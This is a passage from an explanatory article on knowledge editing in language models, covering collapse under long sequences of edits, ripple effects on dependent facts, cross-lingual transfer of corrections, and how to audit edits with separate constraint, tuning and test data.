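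Results from 2026 are much better for some editors. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that over a sequence of 20,877 CounterFact edits, scores on language-understanding tasks fell to near zero with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two other editors, typically within 4,000 edits. With the paper's own method, NAS, most scores stayed stable throughout, though the score on one task declined noticeably. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports largely stable scores through 30,000 edits to Llama 3 with three editors, including UltraEdit and RLEdit.

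Editing longer passages can cause a collapse much sooner. In the ManiEdit experiments on a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights, Liu and colleagues found that two earlier editors reduced accuracy on three language tasks to near zero after 100 edits. With ManiEdit, accuracy stayed within two points of the original after 500 edits.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* traces much of the collapse to growth in the weights. The paper's upper bound on the size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits if the method computes each edit without accounting for earlier ones, as MEMIT does, but only with the logarithm of that number if the formula protects the keys of earlier edits, as AlphaEdit's does. These bounds assume that the keys and residuals stay limited in size, which can fail as a model breaks down.

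The paper's remedy is to recalculate the total update from the original weights after every edit:

W_j = W₀ + B_j·A_j⁻¹

Here A_j summarises the preserved keys and the keys of all j edits, and B_j summarises the output changes that the edits require. Both matrices stay the same size regardless of the number of edits. For a single layer, the result is the same as making all the edits at once, and its bound doesn't grow with the number of edits.

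A model's score on a general benchmark can stay nearly level while more of its answers to unrelated prompts change. With this method, a Qwen3 model with eight billion weights scored 72.5% on the MMLU knowledge test after 1,000 CounterFact edits and 70.5% after 10,000. Over the same range, the success rate of the edits fell from 98.8% to 91.3%. Locality, which measures how often answers to unrelated prompts stay the same, fell from 11.3% to 8.8%, a relative loss of more than a fifth.

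### Facts that should change with the edit

Correcting one fact often means that other answers should change too, but all the tests so far count any change outside the target as damage. If an edit changes Lionel Messi's club from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, it should also change the model's answer about which league he plays in, and probably its answer about his country of residence. A constraint that preserves the old answers makes the model's answers inconsistent.

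Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark for such consequences, which they call ripple effects. One of their examples is an invented edit that adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince. A consistent model should then meet several conditions:

- Carminowe's siblings include Prince.
- Answers that combine facts use the new sibling, for example when the question is about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
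- The new sibling also appears when the question uses the name Prince Roger Nelson.
- Prince's real sister, Tyka Nelson, is still his sister, and his mother is the same as before.

Cohen and colleagues tested MEND, ROME and MEMIT on models available in 2023. They counted only successful edits, and only test questions whose original answers the model had known. Average accuracy still ranged from 38% to 66%. Putting the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights worked better, scoring 29 points higher than ROME on a LLaMA model with seven billion weights.

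The researchers also examined 200 questions that the ROME-edited LLaMA model got wrong. The model gave the old answer to only 20.5% of them. It avoided answering 45%, for instance by calling the matter a mystery, and responded to the other 34.5% with another wrong answer or unrelated text. The edits had usually disturbed the related facts without updating them. A stricter preservation constraint might have restored more of the old answers, which would also have been wrong.

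There is less evidence for newer models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same benchmark to two models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. They scored 33% and 50% on logical consequences, but these figures are based on only nine and eight edits, respectively.

Philosophers study a broader version of this problem, called belief revision, which is how a rational person should change their beliefs on learning something new. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that the difficulties of belief revision also apply to model editing. They also built an artificial world in which the right response to an edit is known.

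Researchers generated sentences about people and other subjects from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Some facts depended on others. For example, a person's likely occupation depended on where they had studied. The researchers trained a small language model on these sentences and fitted a statistical model to the same data. When an edit changed a fact, the statistical model gave the correct new probabilities for the facts that depended on it.

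The language model learned the edited facts but not their consequences. The table shows its accuracy on edits that should have changed the most likely answer to a question that depends on the edited fact.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| Dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| Same kind of fact as the edited one, other subjects | 91% | 90% |
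| Same kind of fact as the dependent one, other subjects | 98% | 98% |

These edits would have scored almost perfectly on a locality test of other subjects. Accuracy on the dependent facts fell because their correct answers changed and the model didn't adopt the new ones. However, the model had only 83 million weights, and Hase and colleagues edited it with one fine-tuning method. They note that a larger model might do better.

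### Can a developer specify what should change?

Developers can write down the scope of each edit in advance, which works well for simple facts. Cohen and colleagues wrote rules for 54 relations, such as the rule that two people with the same mother are siblings. When they checked 200 of the resulting questions by hand, all made sense and 98.5% were grammatical. A developer could use similar rules to move affected questions from the retained data to the edit targets, with new answers.

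The reply is much weaker when the consequences of an edit are uncertain, because a rule can't supply a correct answer where there isn't an agreed one. Hase and colleagues give the example of a model that learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else, and the edit doesn't determine which. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should also change the probability that it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much.

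A list of consequences is also never complete. The rules for the 54 relations cover only facts within two steps of the edit, and Cohen and colleagues say it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect. Even a complete list of the facts that should change would not predict which others change by accident. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that side effects come mainly from correlations in the model's internal representations, which may not match the relations a person would list.

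Specifying the scope of an edit is still worthwhile because it prevents obvious contradictions, such as a model giving the corrected date of birth but the previous age. When the right answer to a question is unclear, it seems best to leave that question out of both the constraints and the targets, and have a person review how the model's answer changes.

### What a corrected test case shows

An auditor who reports an error and later sees the right answer knows only that the developer corrected that case; the cause may remain. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a child as a rabbit because the child is wearing a furry hood. An edit can correct the label on that photograph while the classifier still labels other children in furry hoods as rabbits. Once the developer has used the photograph as a target example, it is no longer an independent test of the problem.

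Corrections can also fail to carry over from one language to another. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) made CounterFact edits in English to a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights, then tested the same facts in other languages. With AlphaEdit, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 97% of cases in English and 90% in German, but in only 54% to 59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. The individual figures need some caution, because ROME's English edits oddly worked better in German than in English. But with AlphaEdit, an auditor who checked only English would have missed many errors that remained in the other languages.

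Verma and colleagues explain that the same fact produces different keys in different languages, so an English update only partly applies to the key for the Hindi question. The output change needed to correct the Hindi answer also points largely in a different direction from the English one. A stronger English edit therefore can't fully correct the Hindi answer.

According to Hase and colleagues, almost all evaluations test whether an editor can turn a true answer into a false one. In earlier work, this was easier than correcting a mistake. Many published success rates therefore don't measure how well an editor corrects real errors, and an auditor should ask for results on errors the model actually made.

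The auditor also needs new cases that share the suspected cause. For the classifier, these would be new photographs of children in furry hoods. For an unsafe answer, they would include the same request reworded, translated into other languages or spread over several messages. If the error still affects 5% of such cases, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of revealing it. Passing this test doesn't identify the cause, but it is evidence against a high error rate in similar cases.

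### Separate data for constraining, tuning and testing

A practical check uses three separate sets of data: one for constraining the edit, one for choosing its settings and one for the final test. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Write down which answers should change, which should stay the same and which are uncertain.
2. Collect inputs from actual use, with extra examples of rare but important kinds, such as dangerous requests and less common languages. Divide them at random into the three sets, keeping near-duplicates and questions about the same subject together. Divide the new cases related to the error in the same way.
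3. Record the unedited model's answers and set the limits for the final test, such as at most four flips in 1,000 ordinary questions.
4. Make the edit using only the constraint set. Use the tuning set to choose the layer, the step size and the strength of any penalty.
5. Fix the edited model and run it once on the test set, with free generation and the prompts used in deployment. Count answers that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right.
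6. Run general tests of ability and refusals as well. If the model fails and the developer changes the edit in response, use a new test set for the next attempt.

Step 5 needs a further control for language models that choose tokens at random, because their answers can differ even without an edit. Running the unedited model twice on the same questions shows how much variation to expect. For long answers, a person or another model has to judge whether the meaning has changed, and the developer should check a sample of those judgements.

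Testing several groups of inputs requires larger samples. With ten groups and a 95% bound for each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 40%. Raising the confidence for each group to 99.5% reduces this chance to at most 5%. Bounding the rate of changed predictions at 1% then takes about 530 examples per group, with no changed predictions among them.

In sequential editing, the developer should repeat the test after each batch, because damage can appear long after the early edits, as it also does in graph networks. Each test should include all earlier corrections and a fresh sample of ordinary inputs, and should compare the edited model with both the original model and the previous version. If every batch flips a different 0.5% of predictions, each batch looks harmless, but after 20 batches 10% of the original predictions have changed.
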